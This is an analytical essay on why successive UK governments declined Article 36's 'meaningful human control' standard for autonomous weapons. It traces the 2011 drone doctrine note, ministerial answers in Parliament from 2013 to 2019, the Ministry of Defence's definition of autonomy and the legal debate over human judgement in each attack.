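# Why the UK government declined "meaningful human control" as its standard for autonomous weapons

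## What "meaningful human control" asks for, and who disagrees about it

"Meaningful human control" is a standard for weapons that can pick out and strike targets by themselves, which the British campaign group Article 36 proposed to the UK government in April 2013. It requires a person to have enough information about each individual attack, take a positive decision to start it, and be accountable for what follows. British governments have never accepted this as a binding rule. They first promised "human control", without the word "meaningful". Since June 2022 their standard has been "context-appropriate human involvement", under which the kind and timing of the human role vary with the weapon and its use.

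The dispute is partly about drafting, but the wording matters because a weapon could meet the British standard and fail Article 36's.

### The weapons, the law and the treaty

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The UN's expert on unlawful killings used almost the same definition in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) and noted that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch endorsed it. The UK has no official definition.

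The person who launches such a weapon may know where it will search and for how long. They may also know its target profile, the pattern of sensor data that makes it apply force, such as a heat pattern typical of armoured vehicles. They do not know exactly which object will match the profile, or when. An armed drone like the Reaper, which British crews flew over Afghanistan, falls outside the definition because the crew chooses the target and releases the weapon.

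The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, is harder to classify. It detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classes such defences as automatic, a step short of full autonomy. It reserves the term "fully autonomous weapon" for machines that work with no human input, or under a supervisor whose oversight is too limited to matter. The UK says it neither has nor intends to develop fully autonomous weapons, though its definition of them has changed over time.

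International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has no rule that expressly bans these weapons. Three of its general rules carry most of the argument:

- Distinction: attackers must aim at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Human Rights Watch's example of the difficulty is a soldier who has to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, which means reading intentions.
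- Proportionality: the civilian harm that attackers expect must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Nobody can state in general where the balance tips.
- Precautions in attack: the people who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, choose their weapons and methods with care for civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A speaker in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explained that this UN treaty has a general framework and five protocols, and that states could add another on autonomous weapons. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal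 consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument at the November 2026 Review Conference. The headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

### The campaigners

Article 36 is a small not-for-profit organisation that works for public scrutiny of how states develop and use weapons. It is named after article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The two are easy to confuse, because the UK has answered the organisation by citing the treaty article. The organisation's April 2016 briefing, *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, complained that Britain treated these reviews as a sufficient response to autonomous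 weapons.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, which called for a pre-emptive ban. Human Rights Watch also helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty, and coordinated it for years. Article 36 hosted the coalition's launch in London in April 2013.

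Two other British groups recur in this history. The United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK) is a charity that builds public support for the UN. Donaldson, Carver and Allde (2018) wrote its report on killer robots. Drone Wars UK researches and campaigns on the military use of drones.

### The three requirements of April 2013

Article 36 set out its standard in *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy. The group welcomed the government's promise that weapons would always be under human control, but objected that nobody had defined what the promise meant. It then listed what control would have to include.

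Article 36 listed three requirements as a minimum and left room for more. First, the operator and the planners must know enough about the target area, why any specific object has been identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. A machine that attacks unless somebody stops it would not meet this requirement. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for it.

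Article 36 also observed in the paper that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, and that this alone does not meet the standard. Its press release for the launch, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), gave the example of a human ordering the deployment of a system that then selects and attacks individual targets on its own. Article 36 would not call that meaningful human control. Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, said the commitment he wanted "doesn't seem a lot to ask."

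Read literally, the press release would exclude nearly every autonomous weapon. The paper is less strict, accepting that one attack may involve several target objects and discussing ship-mounted anti-missile guns without calling for their removal. Defenders of those guns usually argue that the operator understands what triggers the sensor and limits where and how long it runs. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits must be.

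### Why the individual attack

The full phrase is "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The last three words are important because they specify what humans must control, but people soon began to leave them off. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists weapon systems, their critical functions and individual attacks as competing answers to the question of what humans should control. Human Rights Watch (2016) chose the critical functions, meaning the selection and engagement of targets.

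Article 36 had a legal reason for its choice, which Moyes set out in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Article 36, 2016), a background paper for the CCW. The paper starts from the fact that the law of armed conflict binds people, not machines. In Additional Protocol I, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" are human beings, who must judge a specific military objective in the circumstances of the time and be able to cancel or suspend the attack. On this argument, the law requires a fresh human judgement for each attack, so a machine may not go from one attack to the next on its own, however well it performs. Programming the judgement in beforehand would not meet this requirement.

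The weak point, as Moyes conceded, is that an "attack" has no fixed size. Suppose a weapon strikes the individual vehicles of an armoured group. If the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows well, treating the strikes as one attack seems reasonable. But as the same vehicles spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about what else is there. At some point the legal assessment becomes meaningless, and existing law does not define that point. Moyes feared that autonomy would broaden the notion of an attack until a single approval covered what had once been a series of decisions. He argued that a weapons review could not catch this because the review relies on the same notion that is being broadened.

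That concession explains why Article 36 wanted a new legal obligation on top of the existing rules. But it also means that a government could accept control over every "attack" and still approve a very large attack.

### What the 2016 paper added

Moyes's paper reorganised the three requirements into four "key elements". The new element is that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can understand how it works. The information requirement remains, and now explicitly covers the weapon's target profiles, including objects that it would strike by mistake. The requirement for a positive action becomes one for timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention, since a system that runs for a long time may need a way for somebody to stop it. Accountability now extends beyond the commander to the wider system that produces and maintains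 the technology and supplies the information.

The paper also ties control to space and time. In environments of equal complexity, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, and its user has less control. People enter and leave the area, and the commander's intentions may change after launch. The open sea is simpler than a town, so a user may understand a large patch of water better than a small patch of land.

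None of these elements has a numerical threshold. Moyes wrote that each needs a test of sufficiency, and left states to decide how much information would be enough and how short the duration would have to be.

### What each word does

"Human" places the decision, and the legal duty, with people. "Control" requires more than awareness or good intentions, because a person who has made a legal judgement needs some means of acting on it. "Meaningful" sets a threshold, which Moyes derived from two premises. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, is not in control in any substantive sense. Something more is therefore necessary, and "meaningful" stands for that requirement, which states have to define.

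Moyes granted that other adjectives, such as "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary", would leave the same question open. He preferred "meaningful" partly because it is "general rather than context specific". His example of a context-specific word was "appropriate", and six years later the UK settled on "context-appropriate".

In its *Remarks to session on 'Characteristics of LAWS'* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), delivered at the CCW on 15 April 2015, Article 36 called the phrase "a way of structuring debate". The group also seems to have meant it as a substantive requirement, because it put the burden of proof on the weapon's owner, saying that states should neither develop nor use a weapon unless someone can demonstrate meaningful human control over it. It added that whether a state found the concept useful probably depended on whether that state wanted fully autonomous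 weapons.

Heather Roff, a researcher who worked with Moyes on the idea from 2014, has since given a more modest account of it. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff wrote in 2024 that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. Roff also insists that human control means processes and rules, and never meant a person pulling every trigger. The 2013 text doesn't require that either, but it does require a positive human action to begin each attack, so it doesn't support treating good processes as enough by themselves.

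### How firmly the phrase belongs to Article 36

The phrase "human control" is older than "meaningful human control". UNIDIR traces the shorter phrase to a 2010 statement by experts whom the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had convened, and to the November 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons. It credits the longer one to Article 36, citing the April 2013 paper. Article 36 also claims the phrase as its own, and Roff credits Moyes personally. The Modern War Institute at West Point also says it first appeared in Article 36's 2013 report.

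Article 36's undated post *Killer robots debate gets serious* fits this chronology. It discusses the American directive, so it cannot be earlier than November 2012, and it does not yet use the phrase. The web copy of the paper, Boillot's *Killer Robots* (2013), is dated 19 April 2013, although the press release gives the publication date as 23 April.

The attribution is therefore well supported for the published policy formula, but a little less so for the phrase itself. This is because several of the sources are close to the group (Moyes attended the expert meeting behind UNIDIR's paper), and the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) says only that the phrase "seems to have resulted" from the 2013 paper.

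### Refusing a phrase and refusing a test

Article 36 asks for meaningful human control over individual attacks, while the UK offers context-appropriate human involvement. "Involvement" is looser than "control", since a person can take part in something without being able to direct or stop it. "Context-appropriate" lets the requirement change from one weapon and use to another, where Article 36 wanted one threshold for all. The UK's wording also does not tie the human role to the individual attack.

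Roff argued in 2016 that the United States dislikes the phrase "meaningful human control" but accepts the test behind it. The United States prefers "appropriate" human judgement and holds that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. Roff considered the two positions equivalent because American doctrine also places the legal duties on people. Others share the aim but want a different adjective. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, for example, Holland Michel (2026) finds "meaningful" too vague and proposes "mindful".

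A government may also adopt the phrase but refuse the test, which is closer to what Britain has done. A test needs some fixed requirements, so that a weapon or an attack can fail it. Article 36's version requires a human to positively initiate each attack, and setting the mission's parameters is not enough. It leaves open how much information is adequate and how large an attack may grow. The UK has declined to be held even to the fixed requirements. Since 2024 it has nonetheless used the words "meaningful human control", defining them as whatever its own context-appropriate human involvement produces.

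## The 2011 doctrine note and the promises of 2013

Article 36 proposed its standard in April 2013 in response to two British positions that were hard to reconcile. Defence ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but their ministry had stated in a 2011 note on drones that a drone could lawfully pick out and attack a target without anyone approving the attack.

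### What the doctrine note held

The Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre wrote *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 2/11), dated 30 March 2011, to start a debate about what unmanned aircraft could do for Britain up to 2030. Much of it concerns engines, costs, airspace and procurement, but one paragraph in a chapter on law and ethics caused trouble.

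That paragraph starts with an ordinary mission, in which a drone watches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The attack is lawful if the supervisor believes, on the information available, that it complies with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire). The paragraph then describes the same mission without the supervisor's decision. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" for the drone to fire based on its own sensors or shared data, without asking a human. This would be "entirely legal" provided somebody could show that the controlling system had properly assessed military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and that the attack satisfied the rules of engagement.

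This test is stricter than the supervisor's in one respect, because somebody has to demonstrate that the machine's assessment was correct, while the supervisor needs only a belief based on the available information. But the test does not require a person to look at the target.

The next paragraph withdraws much of the "small step" claim. Testing and certifying such a system would be slow and extremely expensive. Distinction and proportionality involve ambiguities that call for sophisticated judgement, so the machine would probably need "some form of artificial intelligence", by which the writers meant more than complex and clever automation. They reported that most estimates put its arrival between five and fifteen years away, or between 2016 and 2026, with some outliers far later. Until then, a human would probably have to intervene at key stages of any armed mission, apart from niche tasks.

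The 2011 doctrine note said that some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" in places with easily distinguished targets and little clutter, and that data from two British missile programmes, Brimstone and ALARM, would help. It said this was unlikely to be much use in the crowded towns and coastal waters where future drones were expected to operate. It also said that the ministry had no current intention of developing systems without human intervention in the "weapon command and control chain".

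Other parts of the chapter are hard to reconcile with the "entirely legal" paragraph. The note places legal responsibility on the last person to order the activity, which assumes that the system stays predictable after the order. According to the note, predictability would fall as missions and surroundings became more complex. On long missions in complex settings, the responsible person would therefore have to supervise throughout, over a two-way data link that need not be continuous. A few pages later, the note describes the human in the loop as having been "a legal requirement which we now see being eroded". It does not explain how a legal requirement could erode, or how an attack without a human could be entirely legal if the requirement still stood.

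It was reasonable for campaigners to hold the government to the note, though not to treat every sentence of it as settled policy. Its preface disclaims any "position of consensus". Shields explained in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the RAF's journal, that such notes go through less rigorous staffing than formal doctrine and sometimes only raise ideas for debate. The ministry seems to have found this one embarrassing. According to Drone Wars UK's *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin*, it removed the note from its website after press coverage and restored it six months later. But Hansard's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2012) records that in December 2012 the defence minister Philip Dunne recommended the note to MPs for its treatment of ethics and called it the first government-sponsored document on the British approach to unmanned aircraft.

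### What Lord Astor promised

Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, gave the first of the 2013 assurances in a written answer on 7 March. He wrote that the ministry did not fund research into fully autonomous weapons and that no planned offensive system was to be able to "prosecute targets without involving a human in the command decision-making process". Article 36 quoted the answer in its paper and read it as a real policy barrier, not just a statement that no such weapon was currently planned. But "offensive" excludes defensive guns, and "involving a human" could mean anything from choosing the target to approving the mission.

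The better-known promise came on 26 March, in answers to questions in the House of Lords. Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013) gives the whole exchange, and the promise reads differently in context. Astor began by saying that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and that such systems might not exist for many years, if ever. He said a few naval defences could operate in automatic mode, but naval personnel would always be involved in setting the parameters.

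Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, found this confusing. He saw considerable merit in autonomous defences against missiles, aircraft and torpedoes, even if they had a manual override, and asked whether Britain had stopped developing them. Astor did not answer yes or no. He said that an automatic system reacts to a few stimuli in the same way each time, as a car's automatic gearbox does. A fully autonomous system would use artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions from very complex inputs, and it might be impossible to predict the result in detail. He added that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control".

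Astor was therefore answering a question about weapons that fire by themselves. He cannot have meant that a person would approve each shot, because minutes earlier he had described naval systems for which people set only the parameters. His idea of "human control" must have included those systems, so he was committing to much less than the sentence suggests when it is quoted alone.

### Article 36's case against the British position

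In its April paper, Article 36 argued that if weapons will always be under human control, as promised, Britain has permanently ruled out fully autonomous weapons. But the doctrine note appears to leave open the option of such weapons, because it states that an attack could be lawful without a human assessing the target or authorising the strike.

Both could be true, since a government may decide not to do things it considers lawful. But in that case only policy, not law, restrains it, and the policy statements of the time were often qualified with words like "currently".

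The group's objection about parameters also applies to the promise, which would exclude nothing if setting parameters counted as control. Article 36 also worried about how autonomy would spread, and saw a hint of this in the note's remark about uncluttered environments. Ship-mounted guns and some "sensor-fuzed" munitions already depend on such environments. Later weapons could react to less specific signs of a target or operate in more crowded places. Since the ministry had given no rule for either, the group saw a risk that humans would gradually lose control.

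A slippery-slope argument works only if there is nowhere to stop, and the ministry could have replied that the law provides a stopping place. Using a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians in a town is unlawful there, even if using it at sea is lawful. This is why the group's argument about proportionality matters so much.

The doctrine note had called proportionality and distinction problems that are "particularly difficult for a machine to solve". Article 36 disputed that they have solutions at all. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and lawyers and states disagree about what to count on either side and how to treat uncertainty. The group called the weighing a moral judgement. It also argued that the law depends on such judgements, because people develop its rules by arguing over them, acting within them and reacting to what others do. Choosing to comply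 has value only for someone who is free not to, and nobody would want to deploy a machine that was free to commit war crimes. Handing the judgement to software would therefore change the law itself, even if the software performed well.

This argument is deeper than the others, but it proves less than the group needed. It is an objection to a machine doing the weighing, and is weaker against a commander who does the weighing beforehand and then releases a weapon into a small, well-understood area, because that commander has still made a free moral choice. To rule that out, Article 36 needs its separate claim that a person must make the judgement afresh for each attack.

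The last step dealt with weapons reviews, which Britain does not publish. Article 36 reasoned that if a weapon needs human involvement to pass, the reviewers must know what kind and how much. If the government could not say, it was hard to see how the reviews could work properly. This argument assumes that the reviews require human involvement, but reviewers could instead ask only whether a weapon can be used lawfully.

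The Ministry of Defence explained in the 2011 note that some fully automated weapons had entered service after legal review. Its examples were Phalanx and C-RAM, a system then in use in Afghanistan that shoots down incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds. The ministry argued that humans could not respond in time, and that the damage C-RAM prevented justified the expected collateral damage. The lawyers who carried out British reviews worked at the doctrine centre that had published the "entirely legal" paragraph, so the ministers' promise of human control would bind them only if someone wrote it into the review.

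### The reply that existing law is enough

In March 2013, before the paper came out, the Labour MP Martin Caton asked for an international ban on autonomous weapons. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, replied that existing humanitarian law was "sufficient to regulate the use of these weapons" and that the government had no plans to call for a ban. Article 36 responded that if Britain thought the law already forbade such weapons, it should say so and support a treaty that made the ban explicit, and that if Britain thought the law allowed them, that was a further reason for a treaty.

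Britain repeated its position at the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May, when states discussed the report by the UN expert Christof Heyns. In Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013), the group's director Thomas Nash called it "meaningless and even disingenuous" to declare the rules sufficient before any public or parliamentary debate.

In a parliamentary debate on 17 June, the Labour MP Nia Griffith asked Burt whether Britain would accept Heyns's proposal for national moratoriums and what the government meant by human control (Hansard, 2013). Burt accepted Heyns's definition of the weapons, repeated Astor's promises and called human control "an absolute guarantee" of oversight, authority and accountability.

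Another Labour MP, Paul Flynn, then put West's difficulty more sharply, asking how fully autonomous weapons differ from naval weapons that work entirely automatically once someone has set their parameters. Burt, who had asked his officials, replied that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". He said that nobody needs to press a button for every shot when missiles are coming at a ship, but that lethal autonomous robots would be "a step beyond".

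That reply conflicts with the definition Burt had just accepted. A ship's gun in automatic mode also selects and engages targets without further intervention once a sailor has activated it. It differs from the weapons that worried Griffith in doing a narrow job predictably, a feature Astor had mentioned in March. The distinction is sensible, but it concerns the machine's behaviour much more than the human's part. Article 36 had argued two months earlier that setting parameters is not enough, and Burt did not explain why it would be.

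On the meaning of human control, Burt said that forces would always positively identify targets as legitimate military objectives, with an "appropriate level of command authority and control" in selecting and attacking them. He did not say what level was appropriate. He also pointed to weapons reviews and promised to place the policy on those reviews in the House of Commons Library.

Burt's account of the law was harder to follow. Griffith had said that robots might never meet the requirements of humanitarian law. Burt said that "they will not", and that existing law should therefore prevent anyone from developing them. Yet he also said that the law was robust enough to "regulate" their development and use, and that British policy was in some areas stricter than the law. Britain had "no plans at present" to build them, he said, but would not formalise this in a moratorium. He argued that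 nobody could predict the technology and that it would be wrong to deny British forces legitimate and effective capabilities, so the government must "reserve the right to develop and use technology as it evolves", within the law.

Article 36 considered "will not" a much stronger barrier than anything the government had offered before, and asked whether "regulate" meant "prohibit". UNA-UK's *Parliamentary debate* pointed out that "no plans at present" seemed to leave open what Burt had just called unlawful. Most of the speech is consistent if it meant that the law excludes current machines because they cannot comply with it, but that Britain may want future machines that can. That is close to the position in the doctrine note. But on this reading "always" means only "for now", and the flat "will not" does not fit. The government nonetheless kept to the speech, and Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous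 Weapons* (2014) shows Astor still citing it as British policy in November 2014.

### Does the law require a human decision for each attack?

No rule of humanitarian law explicitly requires a human to decide on each attack. Article 36 accepted this in 2013, which is partly why it wanted a treaty. Moyes later argued that Additional Protocol I implies such a requirement, because its duties fall on people.

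Two lawyers later disagreed about how far that goes in the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the law governs how people reach decisions as well as the results. A commander who weighs proportionality reasonably and in good faith, on the information available, may act lawfully even if the attack turns out to cause excessive harm. If lawfulness depends on human reasoning, Hinds said, nobody can outsource that reasoning. On that view, the "entirely legal" paragraph is wrong because it lets the controlling system make the assessment.

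Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, thought the problem was technological rather than legal, as Hinds had seen it. He could not then imagine a machine that could weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so he thought using one for that purpose would be unlawful. His reasoning leaves open whether it would be lawful to use a machine that could. Lubell also described a weapon that loiters over an area looking for radar signals. Its user may not know which radar it will hit, or when, or whether it will find nothing and destroy itself. But he considered such a weapon reliable if it can only do something lawful or self-destruct, and he doubted that the law requires more.

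Hinds did not claim that a person must choose every target either. She thought forces were mostly using existing air defences lawfully, because they restricted the types of target, the area and the duration. So even the stricter view allows a human to make the judgement in advance, as long as conditions stay within what that person could foresee. The law probably requires human judgement about an attack, but it does not clearly require a new decision each time a weapon finds a target. How much counts as a single "attack" is therefore unsettled, as Moyes later admitted.

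Burt was therefore right that the law applies to autonomous weapons. But it did not guarantee what he and Astor had promised, so a later government could weaken that promise without clearly breaking any rule.

On whether that calls for a treaty, Lubell gave the British position better support than ministers had in 2013. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that calling the existing rules insufficient would mean admitting to a gap that others could exploit during the years it takes to negotiate new ones. Hinds replied that after nearly ten years of talks in Geneva, states still disagreed about what the existing rules require of these weapons. Lubell expected a treaty to be just as general as the existing rules, so someone would still have to work out what human involvement means for each kind of system and use. In April 2013, Article 36 had asked the British government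 to begin that work.

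## Questions in Parliament, 2014 to 2018

In November 2014 Lord West, who had questioned Astor about naval defences the year before, submitted a written question about British policy on autonomous weapons. This time Astor used Article 36's phrase, writing that meaningful human control was "an emergent concept which the UK is mindful of and working to define", together with "interested parties" and as technology and doctrine developed. The full answer is in Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*.

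Astor also said that in British operations a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. A human also found every target, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, and even then a human had to authorise the release. His account was more specific than anything ministers had said in 2013. If this practice had been a rule, it would have come close to Article 36's demand for a positive human action in each attack. But Astor was describing what British forces did, and he did not promise that they would continue to do it.

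His account also fits Phalanx badly. Watts noted in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, for a 2023 Lords inquiry, that the gun can reportedly track six targets at once and that in automatic mode it engages missiles without immediate human supervision. Nobody can assess each missile in that mode, so "authorising release" presumably meant switching the mode on. Article 36 had already refused to count such advance permission as meaningful human control.

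### What Article 36 asked for, and what came back

In March 2015 an all-party group of parliamentarians arranged for Britain's delegation to the coming CCW talks to meet interested members and campaigners. Article 36's briefing for that meeting, *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'* (2015), asked what a weapon might still decide after a human had authorised its release. For example, if a commander has chosen a group of military vehicles as the objective, may the weapon pick which vehicles to hit, choose the target for itself, or do even more? An answer would have committed the government to a view of how large a single "attack" could be, a question that Moyes later conceded existing law leaves open.

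Article 36 also wanted the delegation to explain how people controlled existing weapons, including what they knew about the surroundings and how they limited the area and duration of an attack. It asked for a list of the exceptions, such as Phalanx, and the reasons for accepting them.

The group then urged Britain to support "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It argued that this was a small step from the existing policy that weapons were always under human control, since Britain only had to agree that control meant more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. The proposal was a bigger change than that, because ministers counted a ship's gun as under human control once a sailor had set its parameters, and such a gun might not meet a standard that required control over "individual attacks".

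In its April 2016 paper on British policy, Article 36 asked the government for an official view of how autonomy would affect the ideas of "human control" and "individual attack". It also asked the government to produce a comprehensive national policy clarifying the earlier statements, and to support treaty negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference that December. According to the group, Britain appeared to be the only state in the talks that had explicitly ruled out new law.

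Shortly before the conference, a peer asked the government what level of human control it considered necessary for autonomous weapons to comply with international law. Earl Howe, a defence minister, did not specify a level but repeated the assurances of 2013, including that a person always set the parameters for defensive systems in automatic mode, according to Parallel Parliament. He added that the government had put this on record "a number of times".

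Howe did not repeat Astor's 2014 statement that a human assesses every target. That omission may matter more than the missing adjective, because nothing else in Astor's answer specified human involvement for each target.

In January 2017 Paul Larkin, who headed the Foreign Office's conventional arms policy team, wrote to Moyes about the new Group of Governmental Experts. He said "an essential first step" would be to establish working definitions of lethal autonomous weapons and of "human control". Article 36's *UK government*, which reproduces the letter, called this a positive development because Britain had not previously acknowledged that states might need to discuss what human control means. But it was also a retreat from 2014, when the UK had been working on a definition with "interested parties". The task now fell to the Group, where any government, including Britain's, could block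 an outcome.

A Ministry of Defence official still used the full phrase in December 2017, telling Article 36 and UNA-UK that Britain had consistently wanted the Group to establish working definitions of autonomous weapons and "Meaningful Human Control" (Ministry of Defence, 2017). In Parliament, though, ministers preferred "human control". When a peer asked in January 2019 about weapons that could operate without meaningful human control, Howe answered that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control" (Parallel Parliament).

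No ministerial answer found from these years rejects "meaningful human control" outright. The government seems to have let the phrase lapse. That may have been deliberate, but the replies follow the 2013 wording so closely that officials may simply have been reusing it. In September 2017, Article 36 was still complaining that Britain had not explained what it understood meaningful human control to mean.

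### "Higher-level intent"

The government was more willing to define autonomy. Larkin's letter contained a definition, which the Ministry of Defence published again in September 2017 in its doctrine on unmanned aircraft (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2) and dropped in 2022. *AI in the UK*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee, reproduces the definition.

The ministry wrote that an autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It can use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to take appropriate action to bring about a desired state. It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a human may still oversee it. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. The ministry described an automated system much as Astor had in 2013, as one that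 follows predefined rules and is predictable.

A weapon must meet every requirement to count as autonomous in this sense, so one that needs no human oversight is not autonomous unless it also understands what its commander wants.

The Israeli Harpy is a radar-hunting weapon like the one Lubell described. Enemark explains in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* (2023) that it stays within set limits of time and place but needs no link to an operator, and that its users apparently cannot always call it off if people come near the radar. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers the Harpy because it selects and engages its targets unaided. The British definition excludes it because it follows a rule about signals without understanding why its commander wants radars destroyed.

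A weapon with cameras and software trained to recognise armoured vehicles could search a town and strike one vehicle after another. Its users would know much less about what it would hit than users of a simpler weapon. But it would not understand anybody's intent, so it would not be autonomous by the Ministry of Defence's definition, and the promise not to develop autonomous weapons would not cover it. It might not even count as automated under the ministry's definition, because nobody could predict its output from a known set of rules.

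The ministry promised not to develop autonomous weapons, but it also held that they did not exist and were not likely to "for many years, if at all". The promise therefore ruled out only weapons that the ministry thought nobody could yet build.

The government's separate promise of human control could have filled the gap if it had said what control required. Astor's description of control in 2014 would rule out the Harpy, because no human assesses the particular radar it hits. By 2016 Howe was describing control only as setting the weapon's parameters, which the Harpy would satisfy because whoever launches it sets them.

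The dispute had some practical importance because BAE Systems and the ministry were investing in Taranis, an experimental stealth drone. Article 36 wrote in 2016 that the drone's tests covered locating and engaging targets, and Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, told the Lords committee that BAE itself described the aircraft as autonomous. The ministry could fund Taranis and still truthfully say, under its own definition, that it was not developing autonomous weapons.

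The army had also commissioned Fire Shadow, a munition designed to loiter in the air before attacking. According to Watts, it was tested between 2008 and 2011, missed a planned deployment to Afghanistan because of doubts about its reliability, and was cancelled at a reported loss of £95 million. Watts does not claim that Fire Shadow chose its own targets, and points out that outsiders generally cannot verify what part the operator played in a strike by such weapons.

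### The 2017 doctrine and its critics

Mark Lancaster, the armed forces minister, presented the new doctrine as a guarantee of human oversight. "Our weapons will always be under human control," he said in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2017), which also stated that Britain opposed the development of armed autonomous weapons. The ministry conceded in the doctrine that other countries and industry "often have very different definitions".

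Sharkey, who also chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave the wording a guarded welcome in The Verge's *UK government says humans will always be in charge*. He said it looked like "same old, same old" but was stronger than before, and was now presented as the government's position rather than only the ministry's. He hoped this implied a change, and suggested that Britain could show good faith by supporting an international moratorium.

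Sharkey worried mainly that "oversight" might mean a person only confirming a strike that a computer had suggested, without fully reviewing the evidence for and against it. He wanted control exercised "in a meaningful and deliberative way". His objection also applies to Astor's 2014 description, because a hurried operator can "assess" a target and "authorise" a release in a second or two.

Article 36 concentrated on the definition, which it called "far-fetched". The group thought the definition would place no limits on systems whose computers repeatedly choose targets, since no designer would claim that these systems "understand" an operator's intent. It found some hope in the ministry's admission that other states used the word differently.

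In the Commons that November, Jo Swinson, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Lancaster to bring Britain's definition into line with the UN's. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2017) records him replying that there was no international agreement on what an autonomous weapon was, and that this was "precisely why" a pre-emptive ban would be inappropriate. He said the "task in hand" was to agree on a definition at the CCW. Lancaster was right that the UN had no definition for Britain to adopt.

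His argument against a ban was weaker. Larkin had made it more fully in January, when he wrote that something nobody can define is very difficult to discuss, "let alone regulate or prohibit". He had also warned that a ban could stifle useful research in areas such as logistics and surveillance, though a ban confined to weapons would not obviously affect either.

Article 36 took a different approach, in which states could decide what human control is necessary and prohibit any system without it. They could agree on a ban without first defining machine autonomy, a definition that might soon need to change with the technology. They would still have to define "human control", because they had not agreed on its meaning either.

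Annabel Jenkin, the official who signed the ministry's letter of December 2017, replied directly to the complaint about the ministry's definition, denying that it permitted weapons "with an unacceptably high degree of autonomy". Otherwise Jenkin repeated Burt's 2013 position that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons could not satisfy it, so they were very likely already illegal.

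Jenkin's claim of illegality concerned weapons that met the British definition, so it did not answer the campaigners, who were worried about weapons that fell outside it. The claim is also odd in itself, because a machine that understood its commander's intent and its surroundings would seem better able to judge proportionality than one that only matches sensor data to a target profile.

### The Lords committee and the refusals

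The Lords' Artificial Intelligence Committee heard much the same dispute from its witnesses. Sharkey told the committee the ministry had set the bar so high that its definition was effectively meaningless. He later told Army Technology that the ministry had adopted a non-technical sense of "autonomous", related to free will. Roboticists use the word for any robot that has sensors and is controlled only by a computer program.

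Other evidence gave the ministry some support for reserving the word "autonomous" for systems more sophisticated than the Harpy, a drone that homes in on radars. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, would not call a system "genuinely autonomous" if somebody had told it to look for certain features, because it would be following a predictable program. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales thought the Harpy was an autonomous weapon. Sharkey disagreed, saying its computing was relatively simple, but this is hard to reconcile with the definition he gave Army Technology.

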